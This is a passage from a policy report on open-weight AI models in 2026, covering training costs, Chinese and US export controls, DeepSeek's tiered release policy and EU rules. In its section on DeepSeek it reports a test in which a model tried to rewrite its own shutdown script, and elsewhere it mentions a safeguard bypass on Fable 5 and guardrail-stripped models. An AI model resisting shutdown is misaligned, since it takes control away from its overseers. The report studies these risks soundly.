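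Money had been a problem throughout. McQuade said that nearly all the leading venture capital firms had turned Arcee down, according to *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In September the company raised at least $150 million, according to a source quoted by Fortune, at a valuation of more than $1 billion. That was about seven times the cost of its whole 2025 programme. Investors offered that much only after Arcee had risked most of its own money and succeeded, and a less fortunate company might have run out of money first.

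### Olmo, Apertus and Prime Intellect

Olmo 3 took nearly as much computation to train as Trinity Large. The $2.75 million cost figure, like DeepSeek's, excludes salaries and earlier research. The Allen Institute for AI built the model mainly for research. Ettinger and colleagues published the data, code, intermediate versions and final weights, so other groups can study or repeat each stage. Such releases give smaller actors both a base model and much of the knowledge needed to make one.

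Apertus took almost five times as many operations to train as Trinity Large, but it was not a leading model. Its developers had aims that Arcee didn't share, such as covering many languages and respecting websites' opt-outs from AI training. At $2 per chip-hour, Apertus's 10 million chip-hours would cost $20 million. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a comparable sum spent on commercial access would have bought stronger capabilities, and that Switzerland instead got independence and a model for others to build on. The article says governments should decide in advance which of these they are paying for.

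Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1, released in late 2024, on chips spread over three continents. The model had 10 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²² operations, a twentieth as many as Trinity Large. Prime Intellect built its later models on other developers' work. It made INTELLECT-2 by applying reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, and started INTELLECT-3 from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Although Prime Intellect could pretrain, and managed the cluster for Trinity Large, it chose downloaded weights when it wanted a strong reasoning model quickly.

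### State-backed projects

Governments face a similar choice with larger budgets. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, counts 50 state-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China up to January 2026. Forty disclosed how they were building their models:

| Approach | Projects |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 17 |
| Building on open weights | 19 |
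| Both | 4 |

Of these 40 projects, 23 used someone else's weights. Llama was the most common choice, and Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile all built on it. But 21 projects pretrained at least one model of their own, so pretraining is within reach of many governments. These counts don't account for the size or quality of the models.

A growing share of model projects train from scratch. In August 2026, CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* put the share at about 40% of the projects it tracked, the highest so far. It attributed the rise to fear of being cut off by foreign providers, and judged that all of these models were far behind the frontier. About two-thirds had fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

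The Tony Blair Institute argues that building national models from scratch is often inefficient, because much of the economic gain goes to countries that build applications and adopt the technology well. This is a good argument against pretraining as a way to get the most capable model, but it is weaker for a government that wants its AI services to keep working if a foreign supplier changes its terms. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) notes that countries typically use national, commercial and open models for different purposes.

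### What "competitive" means at each budget

At the low end, around half a million dollars can pay for a complete project, as it did for EngGPT2. An actor with this budget can gain experience or serve a neglected language, but will rarely make a better general model than the ones it could download.

With $3 million to $20 million, a skilled team can pretrain a good general model. Trinity Large suggests that such a model can roughly match an open base model from about six months earlier, if the team finds a cluster and recovers quickly from failed runs. That is enough to win customers who insist on an American model, but not those who simply want the best open weights.

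A budget of $100 million or more buys more computation than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. At Trinity's efficiency, 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 25 million chip-hours, which would cost $49 million at $2 per chip-hour or $122 million at $5. That much computation would have produced a leading model in 2023. By 2026, a developer with this budget also has to pay for reinforcement learning, and its rivals keep improving while it trains. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on a combined index. To lead among open models, a newcomer therefore has to come close to the frontier.

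A model behind the frontier can be good enough for some purposes. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model did this better than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. A cheap enhancement made up for a weaker base model on that one task, and the canton had a model that no foreign company could withdraw.

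## 2026: whether open releases will continue and what would follow if they stopped

In 2026 most of the strongest models that anyone could download came from a few Chinese companies. The companies could stop publishing weights for commercial reasons, or the Chinese government could stop them. Both possibilities became more serious during the year, although releases continued.

### Who supplies the open models

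Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common starting point for enhancement. According to the ATOM report, which tracks the use of open models, Qwen was the base for 69% of new fine-tunes by February 2026. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives and that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. These counts weight a student's experiment and a bank's product equally, so they measure popularity better than economic importance.

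The supply of the strongest models depends less on Alibaba. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS study of the risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, a company that fine-tunes small Qwen models would have to rebuild some of its software around another model family, but it could still get strong weights from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. However, the Chinese government could order all of these developers to stop releasing weights at once.

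If open releases stopped, outsiders would struggle to develop successor models themselves. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that few developers of open-weight models also share their training data and code. Someone with the Qwen weights can modify Qwen, but the weights alone aren't enough to train its successor.

### From Qwen 3.6 to Kimi K3

Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to publish weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. The company had kept Qwen 3 Max closed, and it then sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Alibaba probably kept these models closed for commercial reasons. Alibaba has a huge cloud business, so it can run the models for customers and sell them other services.

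A start-up has more to gain from publishing. A product director at Zhipu said that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the minds of Zhipu's leaders. Publishing a model made the company famous, and some of the people who noticed it became paying customers. He also thought Americans would not accept an API from a Chinese company that kept its models closed.

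Meanwhile, the Chinese government was considering limits. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that officials, led by the Ministry of Commerce, began closed-door talks with the companies in June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Cheung and Wang report that officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

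Moonshot nevertheless unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day early. Between those dates, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster points out that the same speech called for better protection against loss of control, and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with that protection.

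By mid-August Alibaba had resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8 Max. Like Moonshot, it sought a share of revenue from outside companies that host the model. If those companies pay, a developer can earn money from open weights, which weakens the commercial argument for keeping weights closed.

### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". It would also restrict models with more than 2 trillion weights, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, a report by the business news outlet Caixin (财新网, 2026). Kimi K3 exceeds that limit, with 2.8 trillion.

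How the draft treats a restricted model depends on how it reaches users abroad. The table follows the ministry's explanation, as Xinhua, the state news agency, reported it:

| Route to users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or a light version on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Weights or research already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence or similar easing |
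| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Within the controls, with an automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | Within the controls |

The ministry said it would approve open-source releases almost immediately, so the draft is much less restrictive of open weights than the summer's talks had suggested. But an automatic licence still requires an application, and Beijing could later start refusing some applications. The ban on models trained on core data has no such exception for open-source releases.

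The size limit would be a crude way to hold back capability, because developers can train better models with fewer weights, as home users have seen with each new generation of small models. The limit would therefore restrict capability less over time unless the ministries lowered it. They plan instead to loosen the list by removing technology once it is no longer advanced, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which reprints the ministry's answers to reporters.

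Companies have had to register listed exports since the day the draft appeared, and must continue until the revised catalogue takes effect. They report who is receiving the technology, where, for what use and at what price. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. A week after the draft appeared, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). At least two of the main suppliers could therefore keep publishing models under the interim system.

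### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek wrote in an earlier statement about its training methods that it releases all its model weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them freely. But on 3 December it published a 12-page policy that makes future releases conditional. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes separate approvals for hosted service and for weights, so a model can be approved for hosting but not for the release of its weights.

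The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones:

| Tier | The model's level in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
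| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis against "red lines", protective measures, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and a documented margin of safety below the red lines |

A model can be in different tiers for different risks. If it were L1 in biology but L2 in cyberattacks, its weights would need the committee's approval.

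L1 models cannot advance the open frontier, because by definition a better open model already exists. Any DeepSeek release that gives people with downloaded weights a new dangerous capability is therefore at least L2. If the committee approved nothing above L1, DeepSeek would keep publishing models, perhaps cheaper or smaller ones, but they would not extend what outsiders can do in these four areas.

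The boundaries also move, because a model that counts as L3 today drops to L2 once closed models overtake it. DeepSeek could therefore delay a release instead of cancelling it. A red line, however, may stay where it is. If the line is the ability to give serious help with a biological weapon, for instance, a model that crosses it is just as dangerous a year later, even if closed models are far ahead.

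DeepSeek tests models without the filters it uses in its hosted service, because those filters don't come with the weights. In a November test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the filters and 12% with them. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that, for L2 models, DeepSeek also favours protective measures that keep working after release and will consider releasing in phases.

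People inside DeepSeek will decide how strict the policy is. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety analyses for top-tier models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep safety promises that conflict with profit. The policy could lead DeepSeek to withhold its best models, or it could add paperwork to releases that would have happened anyway.

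### How far behind old weights would fall

If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, people would still have those already released. Nobody can recall Kimi K3 or Qwen 3.8 Max from every computer that holds a copy, and the Chinese draft has no provision for doing so. But no new open models would appear. This would have almost no effect on the first day, but the effect would grow for as long as closed models improved.

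The estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute gives a starting point. It put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If L₀ is the lag when releases stop and t is the number of months since then, the later lag is

lag = L₀ + (1 − e) × t

where e is the pace at which people improve the old models, as a fraction of the pace of closed models. If e is 0, the old models stay as they are and fall one month further behind every month. After a year they are 16 to 19 months behind.

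If fine-tuning and better scaffolds instead let old models improve a quarter as fast as closed ones (e = 0.25), the lag after a year is 4 + 0.75 × 12 = 13 months at the low end and 16 at the high end. The value of 0.25 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured e over such a period.

The same approach works for partial stops. Here are five cases, with the lag in months:

| Case | After one year | After two years |
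|---|---|---|
| Releases continue at the present lag | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| Full stop, with no improvement to old models | 16–19 | 28–31 |
| Full stop, with old models improving at a quarter of the closed pace | 13–16 | 22–25 |
| Developers hold back any model until closed models have been ahead of it for a year | 12 | 12 |
| China stops, and developers elsewhere stay six months behind where Chinese open models would have been | 10–13 | 10–13 |

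The last two rows assume that old models don't improve between releases. In both, the lag grows for some months and then levels off, because releases resume at a later point on the same path.

How much less a model can do when it is a few months behind depends on how fast closed models improve. Suppose the length of cyber task a leading closed model can complete doubles every six months. A model four to seven months behind could then handle tasks roughly half as long. If all open releases stopped and nobody improved the existing open models, closed models could handle tasks 6 to 9 times as long as the best open model could after one year, and 25 to 36 times as long after two.

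Closed developers may also slow down. The same article by 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January for safety reasons. If open releases stopped, delays like this would make the gap in ability between open and closed models grow more slowly, though the old open weights would age at the same rate.

The starting lag is also uncertain. It covers only cyber capability and may differ for other kinds of work. Webster puts the Silicon Valley consensus at roughly six months for the best Chinese models in general, while Raschka's estimate for early December was about three. Two years of a full stop would add 24 months to the lag, so starting from three months instead of six would make little difference by then.

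### Full stops, partial stops and national stops

Holding back only the top tier could have a small or large effect, depending on how developers define that tier. In the table, developers use a moving limit, so outsiders get each level of capability about a year after closed models reach it. Under a fixed limit, such as a maximum level of cyberattack capability, open models would improve in the restricted area only until they reached the limit. Their lag in that area would then grow as fast as if open releases had stopped completely. Users could still get better open models for translation or ordinary office work if developers could improve those skills without improving the dangerous ones.

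Separating harmful capabilities from useful ones would be hard in cybersecurity, because the skills that let a model find and fix software faults also help it exploit them. A strict limit on cyber capability could therefore make open coding models less capable overall. Separation may be easier in biology, since a developer can leave some specialised knowledge out of the training data.

A stop in one country would matter most if that country were China. The table's six-month gap between Chinese developers and those elsewhere is based on one case, Arcee's Trinity base model, which roughly matched a Chinese model about six months older. That estimate may be too optimistic. If developers elsewhere were a full year behind the Chinese models, the lag would level off at 16 to 19 months instead of 10 to 13.

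Some of these developers, such as Prime Intellect and Thinking Machines, have relied on Chinese models. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, these developers would have to find other sources, which might slow them down. But many users would also lose their supplier, and Western companies would have a stronger reason to publish weights of their own.

If only American developers stopped releasing open models, the gap between open and closed models would hardly change. Customers who refuse to use Chinese models would lose the most, because they would have to settle for weaker open models from other countries or rent closed ones.

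### What people could still do with old models

If open releases stopped completely, people would continue enhancing the models already published. This could be productive for a while, because they have not yet found the best use of every model. Open-weight agents could also keep doing routine fine-tuning.

A new technique's compute-equivalent gain can be roughly converted into months of closed-model progress. If better chips, more money and better algorithms together raise the effective training compute of closed models tenfold a year, a technique with a gain of 5 would improve an old model by as much as closed models improve in about 8 months (12 × log₁₀ 5). A gain of 20 would equal almost 16 months. These are one-time improvements, and closed developers could match most of them.

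Distillation could add some newer abilities. A team could train Kimi K3 on answers from a closed model released after the stop, though most providers' terms would forbid using those answers to train a competing model. Continued pretraining could add more recent knowledge, but a model of K3's size would need far more chips than most of its users have.

If open releases stopped, some developers would start pretraining their own models, as Arcee did. If they kept their weights private, each would have to repeat much of the same work. A few well-funded groups would replace part of what they had lost, but a university department or small start-up would have to persuade one of them to share its weights.

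### Who would lose most

Universities would lose a great deal, because they use weights for research they can't do through any API. They could continue to study the models they have, which is enough for some questions about how neural networks work. But after two years their findings might not apply to the models most people use. A researcher looking for hidden goals in the newest systems would need permission and help from a company that doesn't release its weights.

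How much a start-up would lose depends on why it uses open weights. One that chose them for their price could switch to a closed API and pay more, particularly since closed companies would face less competition. One that sells software to run inside hospitals or banks could not switch so easily, because its customers may not let data leave the building. In July Gradient Flow advised companies that rely on Chinese models to have a backup provider and to avoid building products that work with only one model family. These steps would help if a company lost one supplier, but not if every supplier stopped releasing open weights.

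Smaller states have used open weights to build national models cheaply. Singapore, for example, built a recent one on Qwen. If open releases stopped, these governments could keep running the models they had. To get a better one, they would need to pretrain it themselves, rent a foreign service or obtain a model by agreement with its developer.

China might make such agreements with its partners. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai. China's commerce ministry says it will ease technology exports for cooperation among the organization's members. Open publication gives weights to everyone, including countries that China would not choose to help, but if China ended open releases and shared weights only with friendly governments, a country's access to strong models would depend on its relations with Beijing.

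If open releases stopped, people who misuse AI would miss out on some new capabilities. A joint US and UK government analysis, quoted by Webster, found that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Criminals would still be able to download K3, but not a much stronger model two years later. Meanwhile, defenders with access to new closed models could find and repair the faults that the old open models can exploit.

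This advantage would be smaller against a well-funded state, which can train its own models or steal someone else's. Ending open releases would also deprive some defenders of their best tools. DeepSeek argues that open weights let security teams run a model on their own machines and help the public build new safety tools. A small organisation that can't send its code to an outside provider would have to defend itself with increasingly outdated open models.

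### Whether releases will continue

The main reason to expect more releases is that they serve China's interests. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing weights helps make up for this, because developers around the world then improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Open weights also let Chinese ministries, banks and the military run the models offline, without depending on a foreign company that might cut them off.

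Webster expects the government to act only if it sees risks that it can't reduce in other ways and that outweigh these benefits. He doubts that fear of dissidents will be enough, since the authorities already watch online communication closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. On national security, a machine learning engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to use such a model at a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models.

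Because Chinese models trail American ones, Chinese officials may also be more patient about restricting releases. If a new generation of models causes a disaster, the first will probably involve an American model. Beijing would then have some months to block its own companies' releases or require specific safeguards. This reasoning is weaker if the lag is three months than if it is seven, and it would fail if a Chinese model were the first to reach a dangerous ability in some area.

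Others expect or want tighter limits. Chen Bing, a law scholar at Nankai University, proposed in May that basic models need only be registered, frontier models face export controls and security assessments, and the most sensitive technology generally stay closed. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants to ban publishing any model whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find faults in computer systems. The last condition, read literally, would already cover most strong coding models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote in July that he was surprised Beijing still let a model as capable as K3 have open weights.

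Webster's forecast looks more plausible for models somewhat behind the frontier than for frontier models. The October draft makes open release easier than other kinds of technology export, and DeepSeek has restated its commitment to open weights. But both DeepSeek and the government now have procedures they could use to hold back a particular model without a new law. An accident or a serious cyberattack involving a Chinese model could change their minds quickly.

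Companies may also choose to stop releasing weights. Alibaba has shown that it will close one model and open the next, depending on what suits its business. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October ahead of a planned stock-market listing, and new shareholders may want it to earn more from its best models. Gradient Flow expected the first real sign of a change to be how the Chinese companies released their next models. Since then, Moonshot has published the weights of K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba has published those of Qwen 3.8 Max.

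## 2023 to 2026: what governments and developers have tried to control

Governments and developers can try to slow the spread of AI capability at several points, from the sale of training chips to the fine-tuning of downloaded models. Most of the rules they have written or proposed since 2023 apply before a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them.

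| Control point | Whom it reaches | What it misses | Effect after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Developers of large models | People who fine-tune on a few chips | Limits who can run the largest models |
| The decision to release | The developer | Developers in other countries, leaks | None on that model |
| Security against theft | Companies with closed weights | Models published on purpose | None |
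| API terms and monitoring | Customers of hosted models | Anyone with the weights | None on downloaded copies |
| Download sites and hosting companies | People who want an easy download or lack hardware | Torrents and existing copies | Some |
| The enhancer | Companies that openly sell modified models | Private and anonymous users | Some |

### Chip quotas

The most detailed attempt to control both chips and weights was the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), published a week before President Biden left office. Buyers in the United States and 18 allies would have had fairly easy access to advanced chips. Buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes would generally have been refused, and most other countries would have had a quota for 2025 to 2027.

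The department measured quotas in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the standard quota of 790 million came to about 50,000 H100s per country. Outside the quota, each company could import another 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 on 1,024 chips, so a company in one of these countries could still have bought enough chips to pretrain a model of that class. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power, and for s1 it took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

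Chip controls matter more for developers near the frontier. DeepSeek's founder blames China's lag on a shortage of computing power, though Moonshot still trained Kimi K3. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Smuggling weakens the controls further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes December hearings at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

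The strongest open models are Chinese, so controls that slow Chinese developers also affect people elsewhere who fine-tune those models. A university in an allied country can buy all the chips it wants and still have a weaker base model to fine-tune.

### The licence for closed weights

The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. This requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. That is five times the usual estimate for GPT-4 and about 77 times what Arcee used for Trinity Large, so no mid-resourced developer approached this threshold. The Commerce Department would normally have refused a licence for any company based outside the United States and the 18 allies.

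The rule included provisions on enhancement. Closed weights produced abroad with US-controlled chips would also have needed a licence, including fine-tuned and quantized versions, so compressing a model would not have avoided the requirement. Approved data centres outside the allied countries could have fine-tuned a controlled model only if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations. Customers abroad could still have used the models through an API.

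The rule exempted published weights, and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold for closed models would rise as open models improved. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, any closed model trained with fewer would need no licence. Each strong open release would therefore free some closed models from control, though there is little point in stopping a company from exporting something its customers can download. With open models only a few months behind, as they were in 2026, the rule would have covered only the newest closed models.

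The department's export-control bureau gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule (BIS, 2025). In May, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

### Approval before release

The Biden administration had also considered restricting open releases. It asked NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, to study the question, and NTIA (2024) advised monitoring open weights without restricting those then available. The agency recommended collecting evidence on particular risks and setting thresholds for reconsidering that advice. It also recommended that the government keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later (*Policy Approaches and Recommendations*).

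Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, proposed a firmer rule in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their bill would ban developers from deploying a frontier model, including by releasing it as open source, unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme. Developers would have to hand over the model's weights and training data on request.

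President Trump instead set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models by executive order. He signed the order days before House members released a draft AI bill in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December Congress had three stronger proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models even before a company used them internally.

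Requiring approval before release is the last chance to prevent people from downloading a model's weights. But an American licensing requirement would not stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing weights in China. China's ministries have proposed their own licences, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judged that Beijing was keeping releases going while "making clear that it can" stop them. An American law might also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

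For now, developers make most of these decisions. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous an outsider could make it. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available, and released it. DeepSeek's new tiers rely on a similar comparison. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts with each release. If every developer compares its model with the last one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed as a whole.

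### The order to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's most forceful intervention of 2026 concerned models whose weights Anthropic had never released. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

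The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 1 July that the government had lifted the controls, after first clearing Mythos 5 only for US organisations. Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

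The government had treated the use of a hosted model as an export, something the Diffusion Rule had deliberately avoided doing. The order also took effect immediately. By Anthropic's account, it led the company to withdraw a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No government could force the withdrawal of Kimi K3 in this way, because its weights are open. A business that depends on AI therefore has a reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, even if it normally rents a better one.

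Providers can also control individual customers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around its safeguards, but it doubts that any provider can currently block every attempt. The companies Anthropic accused of distilling Claude got in through fraudulent accounts. Providers can also withdraw a form of access from everyone, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning.

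### Protecting weights from theft

None of these controls on hosted models would stop someone who had stolen the weights. The Diffusion Rule therefore set security standards for approved data centres, including a limit on how fast data could leave. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow API, such as one for generating text.

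For a file of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3's, six months works out at

1.56 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 99,000 bytes per second

An ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second could copy the same file in about 35 hours. A low limit gives security staff much longer to notice a theft.

Newer proposals rely more on reporting and audits. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), the July text of one of the three main bills, classifies unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident". According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section-by-Section* (2026), large developers would have to publish their plans for protecting weights and pay for an annual independent audit. Cybersecurity Dive reports that another draft would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine how companies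 protect their weights. EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to guard against theft.

Strong security inside a developer isn't enough if its partners are careless. Both miqu and LLaMA leaked after their developers shared them with outsiders. Security also doesn't limit access to models that developers choose to publish.

### Download sites and hosting companies

After a model is published, a government or copyright owner can make it harder to find, as Meta did with LLaMA, but can't remove the copies people already have. Özcan and colleagues counted thousands of altered models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety guardrails.

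EU law puts most of the responsibility on the uploader. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer that uploads a model to a repository counts as its provider, and the company that runs the repository does not.

Almost anyone can store a copy of a small model, but Kimi K3 is so large that most of its users depend on a company with enough chips to run it. A government could order companies within its borders to stop offering such a model, which would cut off most ordinary users even though the weights remained public. Well-funded companies and states could still run their own copies, so the order would mainly affect people with little money.

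### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU has the clearest rule for people who enhance existing models. Its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. Someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects its capabilities, generality or risks. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

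As with Orca, the number of weights is the same in both stages, so only the tokens matter:

share of original computation ≈ new training tokens ÷ original training tokens

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion weights that was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Training three times on 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would use 60 million tokens, about 0.001% of the pretraining total. Reaching one third of that total would take about 1.8 trillion tokens, 30,000 times as many.

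If the insurer couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, it would use a fixed limit. For a model like Olmo 3, that limit is a third of 10²³ operations, which would take about 170 billion tokens to reach. The insurer would still be almost 3,000 times below it.

Some larger projects show where the line falls:

| Modification | Approximate share of original training |
|---|---|
| The insurer's fine-tune | 0.001% |
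| Orca's training on explanations | 2.5% |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | Under 4% (by chip-hours) |
| EU threshold | 33% |
| NovelAI's third image model, built on SDXL | Over 100% |

The examples only illustrate scale, since some predate the rule and DeepSeek was modifying its own model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. A company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new training data. The Commission expects more modifications to cross the threshold as people use more computation for them, and the growth of reinforcement learning makes this likely. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

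Training far below this threshold can still change a model greatly, as R1-Zero's training did. The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it would also miss a cheap modification that made a model much more dangerous.

The Act puts heavier duties on the original developer. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and developers of such models lose the exemptions available to open-source projects. Kimi K3 is estimated to have 104 billion active weights. A model that size would exceed the threshold after training on 16 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Arcee used for Trinity Large. Developers of models above the threshold have to assess and reduce the risks before and after release, although they have little control over downloaded copies.

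### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Developers have also tried to build safeguards into the weights. Most train the model to refuse harmful requests, but further fine-tuning can remove these refusals. A model that never learned the dangerous material would be harder to misuse.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They first searched the pretraining data for terms linked to biological threats, then used a classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to remove. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

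They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering greatly increases the amount of training needed to tamper with a model, but from a very low starting point. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single modern chip can do in a day.

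The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool found. A scaffold can therefore supply some of what the developer removed. Filtering is also less suited to cybersecurity. It has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with models that are already public.

### The industry letter and release thresholds

In 2026 much of the American technology industry opposed restrictions on open weights. More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They also include smaller companies that train or host open models, such as Arcee, Prime Intellect and Hugging Face.

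The signatories argue that open weights let universities and start-ups build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They accept that developers cannot control weights once released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they want protections based on demonstrated harms, and ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

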